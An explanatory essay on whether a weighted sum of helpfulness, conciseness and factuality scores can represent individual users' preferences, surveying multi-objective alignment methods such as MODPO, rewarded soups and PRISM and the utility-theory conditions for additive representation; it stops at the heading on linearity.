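# Can a weighted sum of helpfulness, conciseness and factuality scores represent diverse human preferences?

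## What does it mean to represent a person's preferences with a weighted sum of three scores?

Developers of AI assistants usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. Then people, or other models standing in for them, judge its answers, and developers train it further towards the kind of answer the judges preferred. The text a person types is the *prompt*, x, and the text the model returns is the *response*, y. The *policy* is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers usually also train a second model, the *reward model*, to score responses as people would, and use its scores to train the policy.

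An ordinary reward model gives each response one number, the same for everybody. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats the judges as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. But people sometimes disagree because their tastes differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A reward model trained on both users' preferences gives the two answers about the same score, and neither user gets what they want.

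A common remedy is to keep several numbers per response and let each user weigh them differently. With helpfulness, conciseness and factuality as the qualities, the assumption is that

u(x, y) = w₁·H(x, y) + w₂·C(x, y) + w₃·F(x, y)

Here u is the user's utility, a number that is higher the more the user likes the response. H, C and F are *scores*, the numbers that a person, a rule or a trained model gives the response for helpfulness, conciseness and factuality. The three weights form the user's *weight vector*, w. The set of scores, called the *basis*, is the same for all users, so two people with different tastes differ only in w. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results is called *linear scalarisation*.

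Researchers already use weighted sums like this. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had people rate responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and trained a reward model to predict all five ratings. To pick training examples, they then ranked responses by 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, giving complexity and verbosity no weight. They chose the combination that best separated good responses from bad ones on a benchmark, so the weights don't represent any particular person's preferences. Personalised methods also use weighted sums, but with separate weights for each user.

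The five HelpSteer2 qualities form a *named basis*, meaning that each score stands for something we can describe. The scores in a *learned basis* are inferred from preference data and need not correspond to anything with a name. They also aren't unique. For example, if we replace two scores, H and F, with their sum and their difference, a user with weights w₁ and w₃ on the old pair has exactly the same utilities with weights (w₁ + w₃)/2 and (w₁ − w₃)/2 on the new one. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that preference data can determine each user's overall utility, but not the individual scores and weights behind it. Reading a single weight as "how much this person cares about conciseness" therefore makes sense only in a named basis.

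### A medical question and two readers

Suppose a patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" and the policy offers three answers. The long one describes the kinds of tablet that interact with ibuprofen, explains the strain on the kidneys and lists alternatives. The short one says in two sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, that paracetamol is safer and that a pharmacist can advise. It is correct but generalizes a little. The breezy one gives a dose, recommends taking it with food and wrongly says that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure.

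The scores below are invented. Helpfulness here means how fully an answer addresses the patient's question, whether or not the answer is true. Ana's weights for helpfulness, conciseness and factuality are (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), and Ben's are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2).

| Answer | Helpfulness | Conciseness | Factuality | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Short | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
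| Breezy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Ana ranks the long answer first, the short one second and the breezy one last, while Ben ranks them short, breezy, long. They agree on every score in the table but prefer different answers, and a weight vector can capture that kind of disagreement.

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one score makes up for a loss in another. For Ben, one point of conciseness makes up for the loss of 2.5 points of factuality (0.5 ÷ 0.2). For Ana, it makes up for a sixth of a point. Ben's weights therefore rank an answer with a false statement about a drug above a correct one. Its three extra points of conciseness add 1.5 to its total, while scoring one point lower on helpfulness and three lower on factuality subtracts only 0.9. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues,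 2026) describes a user who will trade some clarity in a piece of code for a sufficiently large gain in accuracy. A weighted sum fixes how large that gain must be for each point of clarity lost, regardless of how good the code is.

Some methods also allow negative weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) follows a common convention that weights are at least zero and sum to 1. If conciseness is the only relevant score, this convention cannot represent a reader who enjoys length for its own sake. The closest it can come is to give conciseness a weight of zero. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one user can reward what another penalises. Adding a second score for detail would have a similar effect.

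### What a weight measures

The size of Ana's 0.1 weight on conciseness depends on the scale used to score it, so it doesn't mean that conciseness makes up ten per cent of what she cares about. If conciseness is scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 4 and the weights stay the same, the three answers score 0, 100 and 75 on conciseness, and Ana's utilities become 3.6, 12.4 and 9.0. Her order is now short, breezy, long, which is the same as Ben's, even though her preferences haven't changed. Restoring her original utilities, and therefore her ranking, requires lowering her weight on conciseness from 0.1 to 0.004.

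The meaning of a weight depends on the scale of its score, but adding a constant to a score doesn't change how responses rank, since every response gains the same amount. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call linear scalarisation, which takes a weighted sum of scores, simple but scale-sensitive. They argue that weights are an unreliable way to control trade-offs because rewards from different sources differ in scale, distribution and calibration. Lee, Cho and Park write the weights into the prompt, in phrases such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", but the meaning of these percentages also depends on the scales of the two reward models.

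One fix is to stretch every score so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 100. The units then match, but the weights depend on which options are being compared. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide for policy analysts, warns against setting weights by importance alone. In its example, a family buying a car cares a great deal about safety, but safety should get a low weight if all the cars are about equally safe. In the medical example, helpfulness spans two points, conciseness four and factuality three. After stretching, Ana's weights of 30, 10 and 60 per cent become roughly 21, 14 and 64, although her preferences haven't changed. Two studies can therefore report different weights for the same person and both be correct.

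Whether a weighted sum works also depends on how each score is defined. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) breaks a written set of principles for an AI system into 329 separately scored items and requires that a higher score always mean more of the same behaviour. It scores excessively harsh feedback and excessively soft feedback as two items, because on a single scale from one to the other the best point would be somewhere in the middle, and no weight could express that. A conciseness score has the same problem if a one-word answer gets the top mark.

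### Three senses of "represent"

A weighted sum can represent Ben's preferences in the sense that it *orders responses as he would*. For any two answers to a prompt, the one he prefers has the higher utility u. Only the order matters, so doubling u or applying any other increasing function to it makes no difference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) relies on this fact, since a reward needs to be right only up to such a transformation to pick the best of several responses.

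A more demanding standard is to *predict choice probabilities*. People are not perfectly consistent, and Ben might choose the short answer on most days and the breezy one on others. The usual way to link utility to choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(user prefers y to y′) = σ(u(x, y) − u(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

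The logistic function σ turns any difference in utility into a number between 0 and 1, with equal utilities giving 50 per cent. Ben's utilities for the short and breezy answers differ by 0.6, so the model predicts that he chooses the short one about 65 per cent of the time. The gap between the short and long answers is 1.2, so there the figure is 77 per cent. Multiplying all his weights by five keeps the order of the answers the same but raises the two predictions to 95 and 99.8 per cent. The overall size of the weight vector therefore determines how consistently Ben chooses the answer with the higher utility in the model. If the scores have a fixed scale and the weights must sum to 1, the model needs an extra parameter to set this consistency.

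When the reward is a weighted sum, the Bradley–Terry model sets the logarithm of the odds that Ben prefers y to y′ equal to w₁ times the difference in helpfulness, plus w₂ times the difference in conciseness, plus w₃ times the difference in factuality. Each extra point of conciseness multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. This is an ordinary logistic regression, so an analyst can estimate Ben's weights from a record of his choices by finding the values that make those choices most probable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the model: only differences in reward matter, and preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers a first response to a second and the second to a third also tends to prefer the first to the third.

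Developers ultimately care about whether the utility leads a trained model to the responses that the user likes best. This is separate from the other two questions, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Suppose that Ben would put the breezy answer last, because he wants brevity but won't accept a false statement about his medicine to get it. His weights then get one pair out of three wrong, but they still rank his real favourite, the short answer, first, so a system that picks the highest-scoring of these three would serve him well.

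During training, however, the policy can learn to write answers beyond the original three. Suppose it writes one that covers everything Ben asked in a single crisp sentence but repeats the falsehood, scoring 4 for helpfulness, 4 for conciseness and 1 for factuality. Its utility under Ben's weights is 3.4, against 3.2 for the short answer, so training will favour it. An error that did no harm among the original answers now determines which answer Ben gets. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy that shares them.

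### Linear, additive and interacting utilities

The weighted sum is the simplest member of a larger family. One step up is an *additive utility*, which gives each score a function of its own, possibly curved, and adds the results:

u = f₁(H) + f₂(C) + f₃(F)

Suppose Ben keeps his weights on helpfulness and conciseness, but values factuality levels 0 to 4 at 0, 0.2, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.7. Going from mostly false to mostly true is worth a lot to him, but going from level 3 to level 4 is worth almost nothing. The long, short and breezy answers now score 2.9, 4.2 and 2.6, so the breezy one comes last, as he wants. The crisp falsehood scores 3.4 and no longer wins.

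The plain weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) would also fix these rankings, so the rankings don't prove that Ben's utility is curved. We can tell the two apart by asking Ben whether he would give up a point of conciseness to raise factuality from 1 to 2, and whether he would give up the same point to raise it from 3 to 4. If a weighted sum describes his preferences, he will give the same answer both times, because its exchange rate is the same everywhere. If the curved version does, he will accept only the first trade.

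An additive utility still treats each quality separately. With an *interaction*, the value of improving one score depends on the level of another:

u = w₁·H + w₂·C + w₃·F + k·C·F

An extra point of conciseness is now worth w₂ + k·F. If w₂ = −0.4 and k = 0.3, it is worth 0.8 when factuality is 4 and −0.1 when factuality is 1. Such a user prefers shorter answers unless factuality is low, perhaps because a longer answer shows the reasoning and makes a mistake easier to catch. No additive utility can represent this, even with a nonlinear function of each score, because the user's preference between shorter and longer answers reverses with factuality. This violates *preferential independence*, the condition that preferences over some qualities do not depend on the fixed levels of the others.

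Milder interactions may disappear when the scores are transformed. A user whose utility is H × F seems to violate additivity, but log H + log F ranks responses in the same order as long as neither score is zero. Whether an interaction is real can therefore depend on whether the model must predict only the order of responses or also the probability that the user prefers one to another.

### Wrong form, wrong basis, unstable weights

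A weighted sum can fail a person in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

A weighted sum has the *wrong form* when the three scores cover everything a user cares about, but the user does not combine them linearly. For example, a user might want correct answers to be short and doubtful answers to be long.

A *wrong basis* omits something the user cares about. Suppose two answers tie on helpfulness, conciseness and factuality, but Ben dislikes one of them because it lectures him. Both answers have the same utility for any weights w, so no choice of weights can represent his preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points to other such features, including formatting and the language of refusals, that a survey of people's priorities had left out.

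*Unstable weights* change with the prompt. For example, Ben wants two sentences about ibuprofen but as much detail as possible about his biopsy result. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lets both the relevant qualities and their weights depend on the prompt and on the two responses being compared. If the weights vary only with the prompt, Ben still has a utility function for each prompt, and the task is to find which weights apply. But if they also vary with the pair of responses, he may prefer a first answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, and then no single number per response can represent his preferences.

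These failures are easy to confuse in data. Suppose we fit a weighted sum to the choices of Ben, whose value for factuality is curved. The fitted weight will be about 0.7 per point on prompts where the answers range from 1 to 3 in factuality, and about 0.1 where they range from 3 to 4. An analyst who compared the two would conclude that Ben's weights are unstable, but his preferences are constant and the form is wrong. A missing score can look the same. If long answers tend to lecture on some kinds of question but not on others, Ben's dislike of lectures will look like a preference for conciseness that changes with the kind of question.

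## How do alignment methods turn a user's weights into responses?

Suppose a developer knows Ben's weights and has a reward model for each of the three qualities. The developer can then rank finished answers for Ben by the weighted sum of their scores, but still needs a model that writes answers Ben likes. Since 2023, researchers have developed several ways to build one. These methods differ mainly in when they apply the weights, which determines how many models the developer has to train and whether Ben can change his weights afterwards.

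### One policy for each weight vector

The most direct method is multi-objective RLHF. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a policy learns to write responses that a reward model scores highly. In the multi-objective version, the policy answers a prompt, each reward model scores the answer, and the training program combines the scores into Ben's utility u(x, y). A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes high-utility answers more likely. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the goal as finding the policy π with the highest average value of

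u(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from π₀, which keeps its answers varied and discourages it from exploiting mistakes in the reward models. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible policy has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·e^(u(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. If π₀ gives each of the three ibuprofen answers equally often and β is 1, Ben's ideal policy gives the short one 54 per cent of the time, the breezy one 30 per cent and the long one 16 per cent. With β at 0.2, it gives the short one 95 per cent of the time.

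A policy trained for Ben's weights won't suit Ana, so each weight vector needs its own training run and copy of the model. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two qualities, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee and colleagues needed about 102 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to train 11 policies that traded helpfulness against harmlessness, starting from a model with 7 billion parameters.

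Researchers usually judge such a family of policies by plotting each one's average scores. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other available policy is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. These policies form the Pareto front. If training finds a policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights on every score, that policy is on the front, although some policies on the front may not maximize the sum for any weights.

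### Folding the weights into a preference loss

Zhou and colleagues made each run cheaper with a method they call MODPO, for multi-objective direct preference optimization. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. DPO uses the exact solution above in reverse:

u(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Any policy therefore implies a utility for every response. The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. A developer can put the policy directly into the Bradley–Terry model and adjust the policy until the model predicts the judges' choices.

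MODPO needs comparisons on one quality and a reward model for each of the others. Suppose judges compared pairs of answers on helpfulness alone, and a reward model scores conciseness. Call the answer they preferred y⁺ and the other one y⁻. For each pair, training minimises

−log σ( (β/w₁)·D − (w₂/w₁)·(C(x, y⁺) − C(x, y⁻)) )

where D = log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)).

D measures how far training has shifted probability towards y⁺ and away from y⁻. Multiplying D by β gives the difference in total utility that the policy implies. But the judges compared only helpfulness, so to predict their choices, the loss subtracts w₂ times the difference in conciseness. Dividing the remainder by w₁ converts it into points of helpfulness. The outer −log σ is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, which is large when the policy predicts the wrong choice. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, this is ordinary DPO.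 Each additional quality adds another weighted difference to subtract.

Helpfulness and conciseness conflict in the choice between the long answer (helpfulness 4, conciseness 0) and the short one (2 and 4). Suppose a user gives each quality a weight of 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges of helpfulness choose the long answer 88 per cent of the time, because it leads by two points. The loss is lowest when the whole bracket equals 2. The conciseness term contributes +4, so β·D/0.5 must be −2 and β·D must be −1. Training on judgements that mostly favour the long answer therefore shifts probability towards the short one. This is the right result for this user, because the weighted sum is 2 for the long answer and 3 for the short one.

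MODPO has the same optimum in theory as multi-objective RLHF, but it took 4.0 GPU hours per model instead of 13.8 on a task that traded helpfulness against harmlessness, and 9.4 instead of 34.0 on long-form question answering. Its Pareto front was at least as good on the safety task and better on question answering. But the weights on the objectives are still fixed during training, so a user can only choose among the models the developer has already trained.

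### Averaging trained models

In 2023 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to serve many users, called rewarded soups. The developer trains one policy per quality, all from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters, the numbers that define each model:

θ(w) = w₁·θ₁ + w₂·θ₂ + w₃·θ₃

The method uses Ben's weights only at this last step, so three training runs serve every possible user. It adds up parameters rather than scores, and the averaged model is not guaranteed to maximise Ben's weighted sum. The method relies on the observation that models trained from the same starting point often still work when averaged. Lee and colleagues found that it took 18.5 GPU hours for two qualities, less than a fifth of the GPU time needed to train 11 separate policies.

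In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to conflicting preferences. They defined two preferences on each of three dimensions: written for a schoolchild or a doctoral student, concise or thorough, and friendly or unfriendly. They trained the reward models on GPT-4's comparisons of pairs of responses for each preference. Each simulated user had one preference from each dimension, which gives eight possible combinations. The system served each user by merging the policies that matched the user's three preferences.

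Jang and colleagues compared their soups of merged policies with a single policy trained on the average of three rewards, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. When GPT-4 judged the responses, the soups had the higher average win rate against all other methods, 55.2 per cent to 52.5. When 24 crowdworkers repeated the comparison, the prompted policy had the higher rate, 58.7 per cent to 55.3. The soups were easier to extend, because adding a sassy and a sarcastic style required training only two new policies, while the prompted policy needed retraining on all 16 combinations.

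### One model that reads the weights

A soup requires the developer to store a model for each quality and merge the models again whenever the user's weights change. Since 2024, the main approach has instead been to train a single policy that takes those weights as part of its input.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, put the weights into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A user might ask for the response that maximises 0.8 times helpfulness minus 0.6 times verbosity. They call the method Directional Preference Alignment because it treats the weights as a direction. The squares of the weights sum to 1, and the weights can be negative. For each training prompt, they drew five weight vectors at random and generated 16 responses for each vector. They then trained the model to produce the response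 with the highest weighted sum when given those weights. They ran this cycle four times. In their example, the trained model summarised *Romeo and Juliet* in 140 characters, while a DPO-trained model used 869.

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) combined this interface with DPO in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. At each step, the program draws weights, writes them at the start of the prompt and has the current policy produce two responses. An ordinary DPO update then treats the response with the higher weighted sum as the preferred one. This produced a better front than rewarded soups and two other prompt-based methods, but the results depended on how the program drew the weights. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On a summarisation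 task, drawing mostly balanced weights kept the policy near a single compromise. Gupta and colleagues also caution that weights in the prompt guide the outcome but do not guarantee it.

In 2026, Lee and colleagues automated the choice of training weights. Their program continually shifts its sampling towards the weights for which the current policy performs worst. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half as many as rewarded soups. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model lists deer, ducks and others if all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights, it adds advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer.

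In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) also train a policy that reads the weights from the prompt on a weighted sum, but they penalize it when its average scores stray too far from the weights. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 therefore also set targets of 0.7 on one score and 0.3 on the other. Under a weighted sum alone, any user with non-negative weights would prefer a policy that reached 0.9 on both, but those scores are further from the targets. He, Yang and colleagues accept this because they want users to control the balance between scores and do not treat higher scores as always better.

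Their model covered a much larger range of trade-offs than the other methods. Its hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that a set of policies matches or beats, averaged 12.2, compared with 7.9 for multi-objective RLHF and 7.5 for rewarded soups. They also checked whether policies with more weight on a quality shifted their scores towards it in the right order. Both their model and multi-objective RLHF did this perfectly, though they tested multi-objective RLHF on five weight vectors instead of 11.

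### Why designers chose a weighted sum

Training algorithms such as those used in RLHF need one number per response, and a weighted sum supplies it. Zhou and colleagues point out that this lets developers reuse the standard RLHF pipeline. Developers don't need to change the reward models when a user changes the weights, and each new user adds only a few weights. Wang and colleagues chose the linear form because it makes the problem tractable and controllable, and varying the weights covers a large part of the Pareto front. Gupta and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 so that people can read them as percentages.

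These are good engineering reasons, but they aren't evidence about how people judge answers. Zhou and colleagues list the assumption that human preferences combine linearly as a limitation of their work. Most multi-objective methods still use weighted sums, according to *MINT* (2026), which instead selects training pairs by their lowest score.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues made the strongest recent criticism in July 2026, arguing that developers should not add rewards together before updating a policy during training. Two of their reasons are that rewards differ in scale and in calibration, which makes weights unreliable.

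In their own tool-use experiments, for example, the reward for correct calls to outside software ranges from −3 to 3, while the reward for correct formatting is either 0 or 1. With equal weights, the correctness reward can change the total by six times as much as the formatting reward can.

Reward models with the same score range can still be calibrated differently, so a one-point rise may reflect a large improvement on one model's scale and a barely noticeable one on another's.

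Their third reason is gradient interference. A gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters, and different rewards can push them in opposite directions. Suppose one answer is correct but badly formatted, another is well formatted but wrong, and their total scores are equal. The gradients from the two rewards cancel, and the policy learns nothing from comparing the answers. The tie is correct for a user who is indifferent between them, but the policy misses a chance to learn both correctness and formatting, which it would need to write an answer this user prefers to either.

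An earlier approach to such conflicts was to adjust the gradients. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how severe the conflicts can be. A policy trained only for helpfulness scored 9.5 on helpfulness and −11.8 on harmlessness, while one trained only for safety scored −7.2 and 13.1. The paper's method rescales the gradients so that neither objective dominates, and a policy trained this way scored 7.5 and 7.9. A version for individual users gives all gradients the same length, then applies the user's weights to them. Each weight then sets a quality's share of a training step rather than a fixed exchange rate between scores.

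Liang and colleagues keep the rewards apart for longer. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. All of these share one underlying model and differ mainly in a short learned prefix. When PRISM writes a response, each policy gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a number called a logit, and the program combines them:

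z = α₁·z₁ + α₂·z₂ + α₃·z₃ − γ·z⁻

The user sets the weights α, and γ controls how strongly the negative policy pushes the result away from failures. The program then converts the combined logits into probabilities and draws the next token. Changing α requires no retraining.

PRISM's advantage varied widely. On science questions, its overall score for accuracy and formatting was 62.7, against 45.0 for the best other method, when both started from DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Starting from the larger Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it scored 69.3 against 68.7. On the tool-use benchmark, PRISM scored higher on the benchmark's own measure of accuracy (53.5 against 52.1 per cent) but slightly lower on a stricter one (36.2 against 36.4). It also had the highest helpfulness and harmlessness scores on all three datasets that tested them, by small margins. With three rewards, a response took 2.12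 seconds instead of 2.01, although computation grows with every added policy.

The weights changed the model's behaviour. When asked to buy two cinema tickets, it called the purchasing tool if correctness had the largest weight, but looked up show times if formatting or length did.

Despite its title, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* describes a method that still uses a weighted sum of rewards. In theory, each positive policy is π₀ multiplied by an exponential of its own reward, as in the exact solution for RLHF. Adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The mixture is therefore meant to be the policy that maximises α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + α₃R₃, where the Rs are the rewards, minus a penalty that grows when any reward is low. The penalty is non-linear but has the same form for everyone, and users still differ only in their weights. Liang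 and colleagues have found a better way to train for a weighted sum in some settings, but if Ben's preferences are not linear, mixing policies with his weights doesn't solve that problem.

### What the tests can and cannot detect

The researchers chose the weights in these experiments, so the results don't show whether weights can represent people's preferences. To test that, researchers would have to compare the resulting responses with what particular people prefer.

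| Work | Weights or preferences tested | What judged the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Four or six preset weightings per task | Reward models; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one setting |
| Jang and colleagues | Eight preset combinations of three preferences, later 16 | GPT-4; 24 crowdworkers for the original eight |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten evenly spaced directions | Their own reward model; GPT-4 Turbo |
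| Gupta and colleagues | Eleven preset weightings | The training reward models; Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| He and colleagues | Eleven preset weightings and four random sets | Reward models |
| Lee and colleagues | Eleven preset weightings for two qualities, 13 for three | Reward models, including some not used in training |
| Liang and colleagues | Three preset mixtures | Reward models and automatic checks of answers and formatting |

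Most of these tests simulate the user as a weight vector, so they assume the linear form. Ben's weights, for example, rank the crisp falsehood above the correct short answer, so a system that gave him the falsehood would pass, although the real Ben would reject it. Two of the four measures that Lee and colleagues report work this way. Both multiply a policy's average scores by the weights in its prompt, and one takes the lowest result across all weightings.

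Pareto fronts and hypervolumes require fewer assumptions about a user's utility than a weighted sum does. A wider choice of score combinations could help a user whose utility is nonlinear in the scores, if the user can find the right one. But these measures still take the scores as given, and they don't show whether the weights a person would state lead to the response they would choose.

Jang and colleagues came closest to a test with people, but their procedure compared responses on each of three dimensions separately. It counted a win as 1 and a loss as −1, then added the results with equal weight to decide which response the simulated user preferred. Nobody with that combination of tastes said which response they preferred overall, so the comparison could not reveal an interaction between, say, thoroughness and friendliness.

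Wang and colleagues did use an overall verdict, though from a model, GPT-4 Turbo. It judged whole responses and found their policy only competitive with the DPO-trained one, whereas their own reward model had found that their policy offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity. They suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo reflect different preferences. That problem with the scores would remain even if every user combined them linearly.

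A direct test would estimate a person's weights from some of their choices and use those weights to generate new responses. Without knowing how each response was produced, the person would then compare these responses with ones generated from other weights and from a model that allows nonlinear effects and interactions between scores.

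## When can a person's preferences be written as a weighted sum?

Economists and psychologists answered this question between about 1960 and 1976, mostly with goods, jobs and incomes in mind. *Tradeoffs Under Certainty* (Keeney and Raiffa, 2014), a chapter of a book first published in 1976, starts from the problem that often no option is best on every objective, so a person has to give up some of one thing to get more of another. Researchers in conjoint measurement, the mathematical study of such choices, start from a person's comparisons between options and ask whether they can assign numbers to each option's features so that the sums reproduce those comparisons.

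To apply the theory to Ben, we describe each response by its scores (H, C, F) and write x ≿ y when he likes x at least as much as y. This assumes that the three scores capture everything about a response that matters to him, because two responses with the same scores count as the same option. Some conditions guarantee that a utility function represents Ben's preferences, stronger ones make that function additive, and one more makes it a weighted sum.

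### When a utility exists

For a numerical score to represent Ben's preferences, they must be complete, so that for any two responses x and y, x ≿ y or y ≿ x (or both, if he is indifferent). They must also be transitive, so that x ≿ y and y ≿ z imply x ≿ z. If the set of possible responses is finite or countable, these two conditions are enough, as Bouyssou and Pirlot explain in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction for decision analysts.

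When scores vary continuously, theorists usually also assume *continuity*, meaning that a very small change in the scores cannot reverse a strict preference. A reader who compares answers on factuality and uses conciseness only to break ties violates this condition. If two answers are equally factual, she prefers the more concise one, but the slightest increase in the other's factuality reverses her preference. No real-valued utility function can represent her preferences on continuous scores.

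On whole-number grades from 0 to 4, 5F + C exactly represents a strict priority for factuality (F) over conciseness (C), because one point of factuality outweighs the largest possible difference in conciseness. Fishburn (1970) shows in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that strict priorities of this kind always have an additive utility when the set of options is finite, so a strict priority alone is not a reason to reject a sum.

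### When the utility is a sum

The main condition for an additive utility is preferential independence. Applied to helpfulness and conciseness, it requires that for all levels F and F′ of factuality,

(H, C, F) ≿ (H′, C′, F) exactly when (H, C, F′) ≿ (H′, C′, F′)

The same must hold whichever scores we keep fixed. Every additive utility meets this condition, because f₃(F) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Fishburn gives an example of a violation in which a person prefers steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, but chicken tonight if tomorrow's dinner is steak. The value of tonight's dinner depends on tomorrow's, so we can't represent these preferences by adding separate values for the two dinners.

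A person can always prefer more of each score and still have preferences that no weighted sum represents. Suppose a user's utility is H + C × F, where H is helpfulness, C is conciseness and F is factuality, which is at least 1. Answer A scores 2 on both helpfulness and conciseness, while answer B scores 0 on helpfulness and 3 on conciseness. If factuality is 3 for both, A totals 8 and B totals 9, so the user prefers B. If factuality is 1 for both, A totals 4 and B totals 3, so the user prefers A. The amount of helpfulness this user would give up for more conciseness depends on factuality, which violates preferential independence.

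The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if at least three scores affect a person's preferences, completeness, transitivity, continuity and preferential independence together guarantee an additive utility. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory that replaces continuity with *solvability*, which means that any change in one score can be offset by some change in another. It also assumes that no difference is infinitely larger than another. Luce extended the result to three or more scores in 1966.

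### Why two scores need an extra condition

With only two scores, preferential independence is much weaker. Fixing factuality leaves only conciseness to compare, so the condition says only that Ben's ranking of conciseness levels never changes. It doesn't restrict how he trades conciseness against factuality. For that we need *double cancellation*. Let a, b and c be levels of conciseness, and p, q and r levels of factuality. The condition is

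if (b, p) ≿ (a, q) and (a, r) ≿ (c, p), then (b, r) ≿ (c, q)

Under an additive utility, each of the first two comparisons is an inequality between sums. If we add the inequalities, the values of a and p cancel, leaving the third comparison. The version in which all three comparisons are ties is called the Thomsen condition.

Fishburn gives an example that satisfies preferential independence but fails this test. The score s can be 1, 2 or 3, the score t can be 1, 3 or 5, and the person ranks options (s, t) by the utility s × t + sᵗ, which rises with each score. The options (2, 1) and (1, 3) tie at 4, and (1, 5) and (3, 1) tie at 6. Given these ties, any additive utility would make (2, 5) and (3, 3) tie as well, but their values are 42 and 36.

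We can also see the condition geometrically. Suppose we plot conciseness on one axis and factuality on the other, and draw Ben's indifference curves, each of which joins responses he likes equally. His utility is additive if we can stretch or compress each axis separately so that all the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983, a reprint of his 1960 paper) takes this approach, using an older theorem about when three families of curves (here the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves) can be turned into three families of parallel lines.

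We can find the right stretching by asking Ben which answers he likes equally, without asking him to rate how much he likes any of them. Suppose he has the curved utility for factuality described earlier, with grades 0 to 4 worth 0, 0.2, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.7 and straight lines between them, and each point of conciseness is worth 0.5. We first ask how factual an answer with conciseness 0 must be for him to like it as much as one with conciseness 1 and factuality 0. He says about 1.4. We then raise the factuality of the answer with conciseness 1 to 1.4 and ask again. He says 2.0, and repeating the question from 2.0 gives about 2.8. The steps from 0 to 1.4, 1.4 to 2.0 and 2.0 to 2.8 are each worth one point of conciseness to him, so stretching the factuality axis until they have equal length gives his curve.

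Scores for AI responses aren't always solvable. If people grade factuality from 0 to 4, there may be no answer at 1.4. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that the classical theorems still hold when only two or three of the scores are solvable, depending on which independence condition the preferences satisfy. If every score comes in a few grades, we also need versions of double cancellation with longer chains of comparisons, and no fixed length is enough for every finite set of options. Some combinations of scores may also never occur, such as a one-word answer that covers everything. Chateauneuf and Wakker extended Debreu's result to some sets with missing combinations in *From local to global additive representation* (1993).

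### What linearity adds

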